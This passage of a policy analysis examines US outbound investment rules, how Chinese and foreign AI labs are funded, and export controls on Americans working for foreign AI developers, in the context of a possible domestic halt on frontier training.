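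The new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A week after that deadline, the term was still causing confusion and some agencies were still using "AI" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A government ordering a domestic halt could not use the Treasury's definition unchanged, because that would stop work on delivery drones as well as frontier training.

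The broad definition drops thresholds that advances in AI had made outdated. It also removes the need to interpret "control of robotic systems", a use that makes a deal notifiable under Part 850 but which the rules never defined.

A flat ban also has a practical advantage. Investors would no longer have to work out a lab's training compute, only whether the company develops AI. Most AI companies advertise that they do, so investors would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

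The Treasury would also lose some information under the ban, because investors would no longer file notices about their stakes in smaller Chinese AI developers. Officials would have to learn about investment in Chinese AI from investigations, deals under the exceptions, or companies' own announcements.

In the earlier example of a venture fund and three labs, the proposal would ban both Shanghai deals, regardless of the labs' training compute. The fund could still invest in the Paris lab without telling anyone, because the lab has no tie to a country of concern.

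The new rules would not be retroactive. The Treasury Department proposes to keep applying Part 850 to deals made while it was in force. A fund that lawfully bought into the smaller Shanghai lab in 2026 could therefore keep its shares, but it would need an exception to buy more after Part 851 takes effect.

The proposal also covers some of the hardware that AI developers need. It would ban investment in Chinese companies that work on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory used in AI chips) and on several optical parts for AI data centres. Investors could still fund makers of the interconnects that link processors in a supercomputer, but would have to notify the Treasury. In the long term, these limits on suppliers could affect Chinese labs that are short of computing power as much as losing an American shareholder would.

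Biotechnology is the first sector the Treasury has proposed to add under its new power. Rhodium had expected the department to start by requiring notices and perhaps banning a few niche activities with military uses. The proposal instead includes bans on investing in companies that use biological systems to make pharmaceutical compounds or biofuels, mostly without technical limits. If the final rule keeps this approach, it will set a precedent for adding technologies very broadly.

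### Relocated companies, military lists and small deals

The wider definition of principal place of business targets companies that change their legal address but keep working in China. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wants to avoid repeating its difficulty with Manus AI, a start-up that moved to Singapore. Under the proposal, a lab with a Singapore headquarters would still count as Chinese if it did most of its research and training in Shenzhen. A lab that moved its work abroad could escape this part of the test, though it might still count as Chinese under the ownership and direction tests.

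Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The proposal would turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one if the target or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries were on the list. This would change little for AI developers, because the proposal bans investment in them anyway. It would matter more for a company that tests and assembles ordinary chips. Americans could normally invest in it and notify the Treasury, but not if one of its affiliates were on the list.

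News reports differ on how the proposed 50,000-dollar floor would work. Wiseman and Tang of the Associated Press wrote that the rules would apply only to investments above that amount. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) reported that smaller deals would be exempt only from the duty to notify. The Act allows either version. An American could put 40,000 dollars into a small Shanghai lab under the first version, but the ban would still apply under the second. The difference matters more to individual investors than to frontier labs, which couldn't fund a large training run with investments that small.

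### American executives at foreign firms

The proposal would add a reporting duty for Americans at foreign investment firms. An American on the investment committee of a London fund already has to stay out of decisions on prohibited deals. Under Part 851, she would also have to notify the Treasury herself of any notifiable deal she knowingly directs. The duty originates with Congress, which covered directing both kinds of deal in the Act. Rhodium expects it to complicate recusal, because an executive would have to watch for a second category of transaction.

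For AI, the flat ban would affect her more than the new duty to notify. Part 850 lets her vote for her fund's investment in the smaller Shanghai lab because that deal is only notifiable. Under the proposal, she would have to recuse herself from the decision. The lab could still get the money if her British colleagues approved the investment, provided that no American controls or advises the fund.

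### The case for the proposal and the case against it

*Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as stopping adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies". Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can." On this view, stopping an American company from selling a Chinese lab advanced equipment makes little sense if an American fund is allowed to pay for the lab's expansion.

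Singleton's argument, like the Treasury's rationale for the program, is more persuasive when applied to young companies than to rich, established labs. For young companies, a flat ban works better than a compute threshold, because a lab too small to matter today may train a much larger model two years after the investment.

Critics worry that foreign competitors will take the deals Americans have to refuse. Rhodium describes this concern mainly in biotechnology, where American drug companies could lose access to Chinese innovations that European firms could still buy. The same concern applies to AI. If a fund in Europe or the Gulf replaces an American one, the Chinese lab loses the American firm's contacts but keeps growing, and the United States gives up the profit and whatever an American board member might have learned. A ban therefore does more to slow a lab if other governments restrict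 their investors too. Rhodium expects Washington to press trading partners to do so, using economic security clauses in its trade agreements.

The other worry is that the rules make Americans a liability to foreign employers. A London fund that often invests in China may prefer a Canadian partner to an American who has to recuse themselves from some deals, keep separate records and perhaps report the fund's deals to the US government. During a domestic halt, the US government might not mind if foreign investors became reluctant to rely on American expertise. But those investors are not the labs, and a firm with no Americans in senior positions would be harder for US law to influence.

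Compliance would also cost more. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that investors would need "more substantial compliance programs". Large funds can probably afford this, but smaller investors may avoid even lawful deals in China if checking them costs too much. Supporters who want less American money in Chinese technology may find that acceptable.

The comment period closes on 7 December 2026, about fourteen weeks before the deadline for a final rule. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process". The Treasury can still change anything Congress did not set in the statute, including the flat ban on AI investment. It will decide during what Rhodium calls an already shaky truce with Beijing. China is also building up its own outbound restrictions.

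## How much foreign AI labs depend on American money, and what still reaches them legally

Cutting a lab off from American investors slows it only if the lab was using their money or help and cannot replace what it loses. A cutoff seems unlikely to slow the leading Chinese labs. American funds supplied little of what they raised in 2025 and 2026, and Chinese investors offered one lab about twice what it first asked for. Labs in France or Japan depend more on American money, but the outbound program does not cover them.

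### American investors in Chinese AI since 2015

The most detailed count of early American investment in Chinese AI companies is a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, to find deals in these companies between 2015 and 2021. American investors took part in 401 of the deals, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in the period.

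The $40.2 billion is the total size of every round with at least one American investor. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the total went up by $100 million. CSET could not tell how much of the money came from Americans, so 37 percent is the most the American share could have been, and the real share may have been far lower. Some press accounts treated the whole sum as American, including KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, which reported that Americans had "funneled" it into China.

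The study's findings on timing are firmer. Ninety-one percent of the American deals were venture investments, many of them at the seed stage or earlier, when a company may have a few employees and no product. Emily Weinstein, one of the researchers, said that "Chinese AI companies are going to find the money regardless" and that the name of a well-known American backer was worth more to them.

American investment has shrunk a lot since then. In the first quarter of 2025, American investors supplied under 2 percent of the money raised by Chinese start-ups of all kinds, down from over 20 percent in 2017 and 2018, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). Investors of all nationalities also put less into private equity and venture funds focused on mainland China. S&P Global (2025) reported that nine such funds raised $350 million in the first half of 2025,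 compared with almost $25 billion raised by such funds in all of 2024.

The best recent figures for AI alone combine all foreign investors. They come from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), which uses data from PitchBook, another commercial database. Rounds with a foreign investor peaked at 9 to 10 percent of the value of Chinese AI venture deals between 2018 and 2021, fell to 3.7 percent in 2023, and recovered to 7.1 percent in 2025. Chinese AI companies raised $10.5 billion in venture deals in 2025, so rounds with a foreign investor totaled about $750 million, only some of which came from Americans.

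The share jumped to 21.6 percent in the first months of 2026, but foreigners took part in only 2.9 percent of deals. That is about eight rounds worth roughly $2 billion, few enough that one large round can change the figure a great deal.

The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* describes American venture capitalists who have sharply cut their Chinese investments but still spend weeks in the country meeting founders. Part 850 does not restrict these visits or any advice the investors give.

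### Whether the rules caused the decline

The 2023 executive order and the 2025 rules do not explain the timing of the decline well. The foreign share of Chinese AI deals was at its lowest in 2023, before the Treasury had written any binding rules, and it nearly doubled by 2025, the first year the rules applied. Some investors may have pulled out early because they expected restrictions. However, Chinese AI deals as a whole shrank from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, so Chinese investors were retreating too. S&P Global also mentioned slower growth in China and better prospects in nearby markets.

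A proper test would compare American participation in Chinese AI and chip funding rounds with American participation in sectors the rules don't cover, before and after January 2025. It would also need to check whether the AI companies that lost American backers grew more slowly than similar companies that never had any. The figures above can't be used for this test because they combine either all foreign investors or all sectors.

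Even a well-designed study would have little data. Foreigners join fewer than 3 percent of the roughly one thousand Chinese AI deals made each year, or at most about 30. Since April 2026 Beijing has also been turning American investors away, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two governments' rules in later data.

### How the leading Chinese labs pay for their work

The leading Chinese labs have different sources of money, and an American investor has different legal options with each.

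| Lab | Main sources of money | What an American can still lawfully buy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder; since June 2026, also Chinese companies, venture funds and state-owned groups | Listed shares in its backers, such as Tencent |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Their other businesses | Their listed shares |
| ByteDance | Its other businesses | No listed shares; a private purchase has to pass the Part 850 tests |
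| Moonshot | Private funding rounds | No listed shares yet; a private purchase has to pass the Part 850 tests |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Private rounds, then Hong Kong listings | Their listed shares, including new ones |

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a lab that did well without American investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune with the hedge fund High-Flyer and refused outside money for years. The lab closed its first external round in June 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) put the company's value at more than $50 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang supplied a controlling share of the money. The largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

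A second round followed in October. DeepSeek first aimed for 50 billion yuan, doubled the target because of heavy demand, and raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. Registration records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that Tencent and CATL were again the largest contributors, each with about 9.6 percent of the round. China Mobile, which is state-owned, and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 percent. The round valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion and was about 20 times the combined value of all 2025 Chinese AI rounds that included any foreign investor.

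Some American money may still have reached DeepSeek indirectly. The records list several venture funds but not their investors. An American pension fund with a passive stake in one of those funds might not have broken any rule, for example if it committed its money before January 2025. Americans can also buy shares in Tencent, which owns part of DeepSeek, although Tencent receives nothing when one shareholder sells to another.

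Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI research with income from shopping, cloud computing, games and advertising. Losing American shareholders would probably lower their share prices, which would make it more expensive to pay staff in stock, but it would not take away the income that pays for training.

ByteDance also has a large business of its own, but its shares do not trade on an exchange. American firms such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic bought stakes before the outbound program existed, and Part 850 does not require them to sell. A new American investor who buys shares from one of them is still acquiring equity, so the usual tests apply even though ByteDance gets none of the money.

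Among the well-known labs, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, depends most on private rounds. It raised $1 billion in February 2024 and $700 million in January 2026, when investors valued it at $10 billion. By May it was seeking another $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, according to Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. Under Part 850, an American could join a Moonshot round only if the lab's models stayed at or below the compute threshold for a ban and had no banned use. The Treasury's proposed rule would prohibit even those investments.

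### Buying new shares in Hong Kong

The stock market is the widest legal route for American money into a Chinese frontier lab. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised $559 million. MiniMax listed the next day and raised $619 million. Two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, listed there at about the same time, and Tng and George calculate that the four companies raised $2.4 billion within eight days.

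Part 850 exempts publicly traded securities, but for most of 2025 it was unclear whether that included shares bought in a company's initial public offering (IPO), when the money goes to the company itself. The Treasury answered on 23 December 2025, sixteen days before Zhipu's listing. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) goes through the answers:

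- **IPO shares.** An American may sign an agreement before the listing to buy shares in it, as long as the shares are publicly traded when she acquires them.
- **Later share sales.** She may buy new shares from a company that has already listed, if they are interchangeable with the ones on the market.
- **Convertible securities.** She may buy an instrument that converts only into publicly traded shares, but has to assess the conversion separately.
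- **Directors.** She may hold the right to nominate a director if similar shareholders have it too. A right to appoint one still takes the purchase outside the exception.

The last answer reversed the Treasury's earlier position. Shareholders can generally nominate a director once they own 2.5 percent of a Hong Kong company or 1 percent of a mainland one. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) points out that the earlier position had therefore in effect capped how much of these companies an American could hold.

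Under this guidance, an American fund can legally send new money to a listed Chinese lab that is training above the compute threshold for a ban. McDermott Will & Schulte thinks the guidance probably covers cornerstone investors, who commit to a block of shares before the listing. Cleary Gottlieb is slightly more cautious, saying such purchases "may still qualify".

Americans may still buy publicly traded shares in a blacklisted lab such as Zhipu, which the Commerce Department added to the Entity List in January 2025.

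Cornerstone investors are a difficult case for the Treasury's theory that an investor's involvement matters more than the money. Companies listing in Hong Kong name these investors in the prospectus, and they want famous ones because their presence attracts other buyers. Help attracting investors is one of the intangible benefits the program is supposed to deny to Chinese firms.

Listed companies can also raise more money by selling new shares. Biren was seeking about $510 million this way nine months after it listed, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), a weekly digest of Chinese AI news. Moonshot has considered a listing, and the video company Kuaishou is planning one worth more than $1 billion for its AI unit, Kling. Each new listing makes another developer available to American investors.

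Americans can also make ordinary loans to a Chinese lab. But lenders tend to prefer large or established companies, so loans are of little use to a new lab.

Customers are another source of American money. A company in Ohio that pays a Chinese developer for access to its models is buying a service, which the outbound program does not regulate. By one measure in China Money Network's *China's AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), a summary of a Fortune commentary, Chinese models now handle over half of token traffic (the text that models read and write), up from 1.2 percent in 2024. Income from American customers could grow during a domestic halt, because some would switch if Chinese models kept improving while American ones did not. Their payments would help fund the training that the halt was meant to prevent. Users who download an open-weight model and run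 it themselves, however, pay the developer nothing.

### Who replaces American investors

The Chinese state is the most obvious substitute for American money. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to Tng and George. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's October round.

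Private Chinese money has also returned to AI. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports that the sector attracted over 300 billion yuan, about $45 billion, in the first six months of 2026. PitchBook's venture figures also show money returning, but they suggest a far smaller total, so the two sources evidently count different kinds of funding.

The commentary that China Money Network summarises is much gloomier. It argues that a lack of funding threatens the future of Chinese AI, because American AI companies received over $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026 and Chinese start-ups have nothing comparable. Chinese labs must also pay specialists rising salaries. According to the commentary, state funds do not solve the problem, because they favour already well-developed companies.

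Both accounts are probably right, about different companies. The famous labs have plenty of investors, while new ones are struggling to raise money. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to Tng and George. American investors used to be most active at that stage, so the outbound program probably does more to hold back a future competitor of DeepSeek than DeepSeek itself. That effect would matter little in a halt of one or two years, because a company founded today is unlikely to reach the frontier in that time, but it could matter a lot over ten years.

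For the established labs, computing power is harder to get than money. In a Rhodium Group scenario with strict American enforcement and slow growth in Chinese chip production, the United States would have 17 times as much computing capacity in 2030 as Chinese firms could use. Another billion dollars from an American fund wouldn't let a lab in that position train a much larger model. Some of the money would go into higher prices for the same scarce chips. It could still pay for better salaries or smuggled hardware, so cutting it off would have some effect, but probably much less than restricting the chips.

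Investors from other countries can replace Americans too. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu in 2024. No American rule stops a Gulf fund from doing this unless an American controls or advises the fund. The European Union has done little more than study the issue. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, and to report by June 2026.

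### Beijing's own limits on American money

The Chinese government has also started to restrict American investment. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Chinese agencies had told several private technology firms, including Moonshot, to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) also named StepFun, another model developer. Some reports said that ByteDance had received the same instruction, but Reuters issued a correction saying that regulators had decided on restrictions for ByteDance and had not necessarily told the company.

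Beijing was reacting to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review of foreign investment to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Manus does not seem to have suffered much financially. By October it had raised more than $500 million in new funding and was reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng.

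China may further limit who can fund its AI start-ups. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that commerce officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in early summer. One person familiar with the talks said the officials raised the possibility of such restrictions. The officials had not settled the details, and the newspaper could not establish whether the measures would take effect.

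An American investor who wants part of a Moonshot round now needs the deal to be legal at home and approved by Beijing. Lazarus thinks the Chinese requirement has roughly the same effect as a ban. It would help a government planning a halt, but that government could not rely on it, because Beijing restricts American money to avoid losing control of important companies and can still approve any deal it likes. If a halt left American investors with billions of dollars and few labs to fund at home, Chinese officials could decide to accept some of that money. The reported instructions also concern private funding rounds, so they would not obviously stop Americans from buying shares in Hong Kong.

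### Labs outside the countries of concern

Like the Paris lab in the earlier example, labs in Britain, Israel, Japan and the Gulf are normally outside the outbound program. Americans have used that freedom for several large deals:

- Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and took a seat on its board.
- General Catalyst, an American venture firm, led a €600 million round for the French developer Mistral in June 2024.
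- Three American firms, New Enterprise Associates, Khosla Ventures and Lux Capital, led a round of about $200 million for Sakana AI in Tokyo in September 2024.

American investors do not always lead foreign AI labs' funding rounds. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, was the largest investor, and Nvidia and several American venture firms also took part. If the United States had barred the American investors, Mistral would probably still have raised a large sum.

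Some foreign research is done inside American companies and does not need a funding round. Google DeepMind in London gets its money from its American parent, Alphabet. Safe Superintelligence, an American company founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in California and Tel Aviv. If a halt applied only to training inside the United States, Alphabet or Safe Superintelligence could try to move work abroad with money it already had, and the outbound program would not restrict the transfer.

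The American money that could move abroad is large compared with what foreign labs raise today. According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), American investors put $124 billion of venture capital into AI companies worldwide in 2025. AI companies in the European Union raised $15.8 billion that year, and those in Britain raised $13.8 billion. If American investors moved a tenth of that $124 billion to the European Union, its AI companies would raise almost 80 percent more venture capital.

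Investors might move far less money than that. A halt on frontier training would leave most AI companies in the United States free to operate, and investors could put more money into those that build applications on existing models. The money that did move abroad would probably buy more progress in France than in China, because French labs can buy the best American chips far more easily. Gulf labs fall in between, since they have plenty of capital but need American licences for advanced chips.

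Even if the outbound program applied to every country, it would not cover the foreigners who now invest in American labs. AI companies in the United States raised $194 billion in 2025, much more than American investors spent on AI worldwide, so foreign investors must have supplied tens of billions of that. European and British investors together put more into AI than companies in Europe and Britain raised. If a halt made American labs a poor investment, a London fund could sell its shares in one and put the money into a lab in Paris. No US investment rule would apply unless an American controlled or advised the fund.

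## What US persons may and may not do for foreign AI developers

The outbound investment program does not stop Americans from taking jobs at foreign AI labs or advising them for a fee. The export regulations restrict such help in some cases, but they mainly target weapons programs and chip factories. An American engineer is still largely free to train models for a lab in Paris and, on the most likely reading of the regulations, for many labs in Beijing.

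### Weapons, military intelligence and chip factories

The US-person rule, Section 744.6, has two lists of restricted activities. In the eCFR text of August 2026, paragraph (b) bars a US person from supporting any of the following without a licence from BIS:

- nuclear explosive devices, outside a list of exempt countries;
- missiles, in certain listed countries;
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, and whole plants for making some of their ingredients outside a group of partner countries;
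- military-intelligence uses and users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries under stricter US restrictions, such as Iran.

"Support" is defined broadly. It includes moving goods, even entirely foreign ones, between or within foreign countries when the person knows that a listed program or user will get them. It also includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed activity, even if no goods are involved. The rule can cover a consultant, a banker who arranges financing or an engineer on the payroll. BIS reviews licence applications for military-intelligence work with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement for that work usually amounts to a ban.

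However, military intelligence is much narrower than the military. The term roughly covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces and the work that serves them. An American who trained a model to plan supply routes for the Chinese army would not obviously be supporting military intelligence.

Paragraph (c) lets BIS extend the rule by informing US persons that an activity needs a licence because it could involve support for something in paragraph (b). BIS can notify one person, even orally at first, or publish the notice for everyone. It used this power in October 2022 to restrict help for advanced chipmaking. Fortune (2022) described the change as the first time export controls on China had extended to people, although the limits on weapons work already applied to individuals.

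The chipmaking limits apply in Macau and in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. They cover Americans who authorise, deliver or service items for restricted factories, such as an engineer who repairs a chipmaking machine. Unlike the limits on weapons work, they do not cover every job at a factory.

Training an AI model is on neither list. BIS could try to add it by issuing a notice that training for Chinese labs could involve support for weapons or military intelligence, though Congress has limited what the Commerce Department may regulate. This would be harder to argue for a lab in Paris, because France is not on the list of military-intelligence countries. BIS would probably have to argue that frontier training could involve support for chemical or biological weapons, which the rule covers in every country.

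### What the exclusions leave out

The rule has three exclusions that sound useful to an AI researcher, but all three apply only to the chipmaking limits.

Clerical and administrative staff may arrange a shipment, prepare the financial documents or otherwise carry out someone else's decision to approve it, but this exemption does not cover work for a Chinese military-intelligence agency.

Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries are also exempt from the chipmaking limits, unless a company based in a D:5 country or Macau owns most of the employer. The exemption depends on whom the person is working for at the time, so a freelancer may do a job for a Dutch equipment maker without a licence but needs one to do the same job for a Chinese firm. If BIS copied this exemption into a rule on AI training, Americans could keep working for labs in partner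 countries such as Britain, France and Japan. That would suit a policy aimed at China but defeat much of the purpose of a halt.

The last exclusion covers published information and fundamental research, which the export regulations as a whole also exclude. Information counts as published once the public can get it and freely pass it on, for example from a journal, an open conference or a website. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

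An American may present a published paper in Beijing and answer questions about its contents. She may also post a new training method online, where Chinese labs can read it. Most training research inside a frontier lab does not qualify as fundamental research because the lab keeps the results secret for commercial reasons, but the lab can change that by deciding to publish.

Paragraph (b) can prohibit a job even if the work uses only published methods. An engineer who trains a model for a military-intelligence agency still assists it through her employment when every technique she uses is in a textbook.

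### The policy statement of May 2025

BIS came closest to applying the rule to AI training on 13 May 2025, when it issued its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The statement describes three kinds of activity that may require a licence. Two involve supplying advanced chips or changing how a data centre uses them. The third is a US person's support or employment when there is knowledge that it "may assist the training of AI models" for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

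On its own, that would cover almost any American on a Chinese lab's training team. But the sentence introducing the three activities adds another condition. They may require a licence when there is knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user" (WMD means weapons of mass destruction). The disagreement is over how far this condition narrows the coverage.

Several law firms apply the condition in full. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), the warning to US persons concerns training for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) and Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both apply the condition to all three activities. However, Mayer Brown's shorter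 summary of the same statement omits the condition and mentions only training for parties in countries of concern.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats the two conditions as steps. A US person first works out whether her support would help train a model for a Chinese customer. If so, that is a red flag, and ignoring it could be enough for BIS to bring a case. She then has to consider the red flag when assessing whether she has knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Baker McKenzie similarly advises people to confirm that no such use or user is involved.

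Other firms put more weight on whether the customer is Chinese. Steptoe's overview mentions the military condition, but its example of work that may need a licence is any job known to assist training for a company headquartered in China. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger licence requirements, and expects more enforcement against services that assist Chinese training. Freshfields warns that BIS could infer knowledge of a prohibited use from AI work involving a Chinese party.

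The narrow reading fits the text best. BIS presented the statement as an update to earlier advisory opinions and did not invoke its power under paragraph (c), so the statement cannot easily add a new activity to the rule. BIS also warned that it may blacklist foreign parties for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence "even where no violation of the EAR [Export Administration Regulations] occurs". That warning would make little sense if all such training were already illegal without a licence.

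Still, an engineer cannot protect herself by avoiding the facts. As under Part 850, being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness from a conscious disregard of known facts. Suppose she works at DeepSeek. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations, according to the Miami Herald. The report does not prove that her model will serve military intelligence, but if BIS investigated her, she would have to explain what she did after reading it.

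Here is what the readings would mean for an American in several jobs:

| Job | Military condition applies in full | Chinese training is a red flag | Chinese training is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a commercial model in Beijing, with no sign of military-intelligence use | No licence | No licence if a careful inquiry finds no such use | Licence |
| Does the same work after credible reports that the lab helps military intelligence | Depends on how closely the reports relate to her model | Licence, unless she can resolve the doubt | Licence |
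| Runs the payroll at a Beijing lab with no sign of military-intelligence use | No licence | Probably no licence | Unclear, because payroll may indirectly assist training |
| Trains a commercial model in Paris for a French company | No licence | No licence | No licence |

Taken literally, the phrase "may assist or benefit" covers work on any open-weight model, because a military-intelligence agency can download it. That interpretation would also cover Americans who release open-weight models from California, and BIS probably did not intend it.

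The lab's chips may pose a more immediate problem for the engineer. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on General Prohibition 10, which forbids using, buying or servicing an item under US export jurisdiction while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips fall into this category. Steptoe notes that the prohibition applies to companies anywhere in the world, even if no American is involved. An American who launches training runs on these chips is arguably using them, whatever the model is for. The same argument applies if she knows that the lab's Nvidia chips were smuggled. The prohibition may restrict many jobs at Chinese labs more tightly than the US-person rule does.

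### Sharing know-how

Telling new colleagues what a former employer knew is a separate issue from taking the job. The export regulations treat unpublished technical information as "technology", and sharing it in conversation can be an export, just as emailing a file can.

Whether the export needs a licence depends mostly on what the information is about. The Commerce Department's control list covers technology for developing and producing advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It has no general entry for methods of training language models. Information that is covered by the regulations but not on the list falls into a residual category called EAR99, which can be sent to most countries without a licence. A chip designer who leaves for Beijing therefore faces many more restrictions than a researcher who knows how to keep a large training run stable, although a lab trying to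 reach the frontier might want the researcher just as much.

The same distinction applies inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an employee who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum, the regulations treat this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a deemed export. Buchalter (2026), a law firm that advises technology employers on hiring, notes that immigration compliance has traditionally focused on visas, wage filings and employment verification, which would not reveal a deemed export.

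Deemed-export rules do little to keep training methods from foreign researchers. Those methods are mostly EAR99, a classification that usually requires no export licence, so a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa can lawfully learn nearly everything an American lab knows about training. If he then leaves the US and stops being a US person, the technology he takes stays under US jurisdiction, but he can usually share EAR99 information with an ordinary company in Shanghai without a licence.

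BIS can use the Entity List to require a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that goes to a listed organisation, including EAR99 technology. The list restricts items rather than employment, so an American may take a job at a listed lab such as Zhipu if her work does not breach the US-person rule. However, she would need a licence to tell her colleagues about unpublished methods from her previous job in the US. She would not need one to use her general skills, published research or anything she works out after arriving. In practice, it would be difficult to tell which of her ideas draw on the unpublished methods.

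BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend the restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place through 10 January 2027. Until then, a parent company's listing does not automatically cover a subsidiary with its own legal identity.

Trade-secret law covers much of what the export regulations do not. Taking an employer's secret code, data or training recipes to a competitor can be a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the person means to benefit a foreign government. The federal statute also applies to thefts committed abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if some step toward the theft was taken inside the United States. It does not stop researchers from using their general skill and experience, and California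 does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

Trade-secret law would have a further weakness in a domestic halt, because it protects the owner of a secret, who may share it with anyone. An American developer that could no longer train models at home could send its methods to its London office, or license them to a lab in Paris, without breaking that law. Since the methods are mostly EAR99, the developer would normally not need an export licence either.

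### The control on model weights that never took effect

The regulations briefly contained an entry for trained models themselves, ECCN 4E091, created by the AI Diffusion Rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. The rule had exceptions for some companies and destinations.

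The regulatory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule* shows that the rule also applied to some closed models made outside the United States. It did so through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Such a provision could matter in a halt because it gives the US government a legal claim over a foreign lab's model even if no American works there. It would still regulate only the movement of finished weights, not training.

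Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce it, two days before the compliance date that BIS (2025) had set for most of its provisions. Baker McKenzie concluded at the time that the classification had "effectively been removed", although it was still in the regulations.

BIS formally deleted 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the deletion among the rule's main changes. The same rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries.

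The deletion changed little in practice, but officials can no longer revive the weights control just by deciding to enforce it, as they could before November. They would have to write a new one, which they could do fairly quickly because the export-control statute lets BIS issue such rules without first seeking public comment. For now, there is usually no export classification that stops an American company from moving closed weights to its London office. Sending the weights to a listed organisation or for a prohibited use would still require a licence.

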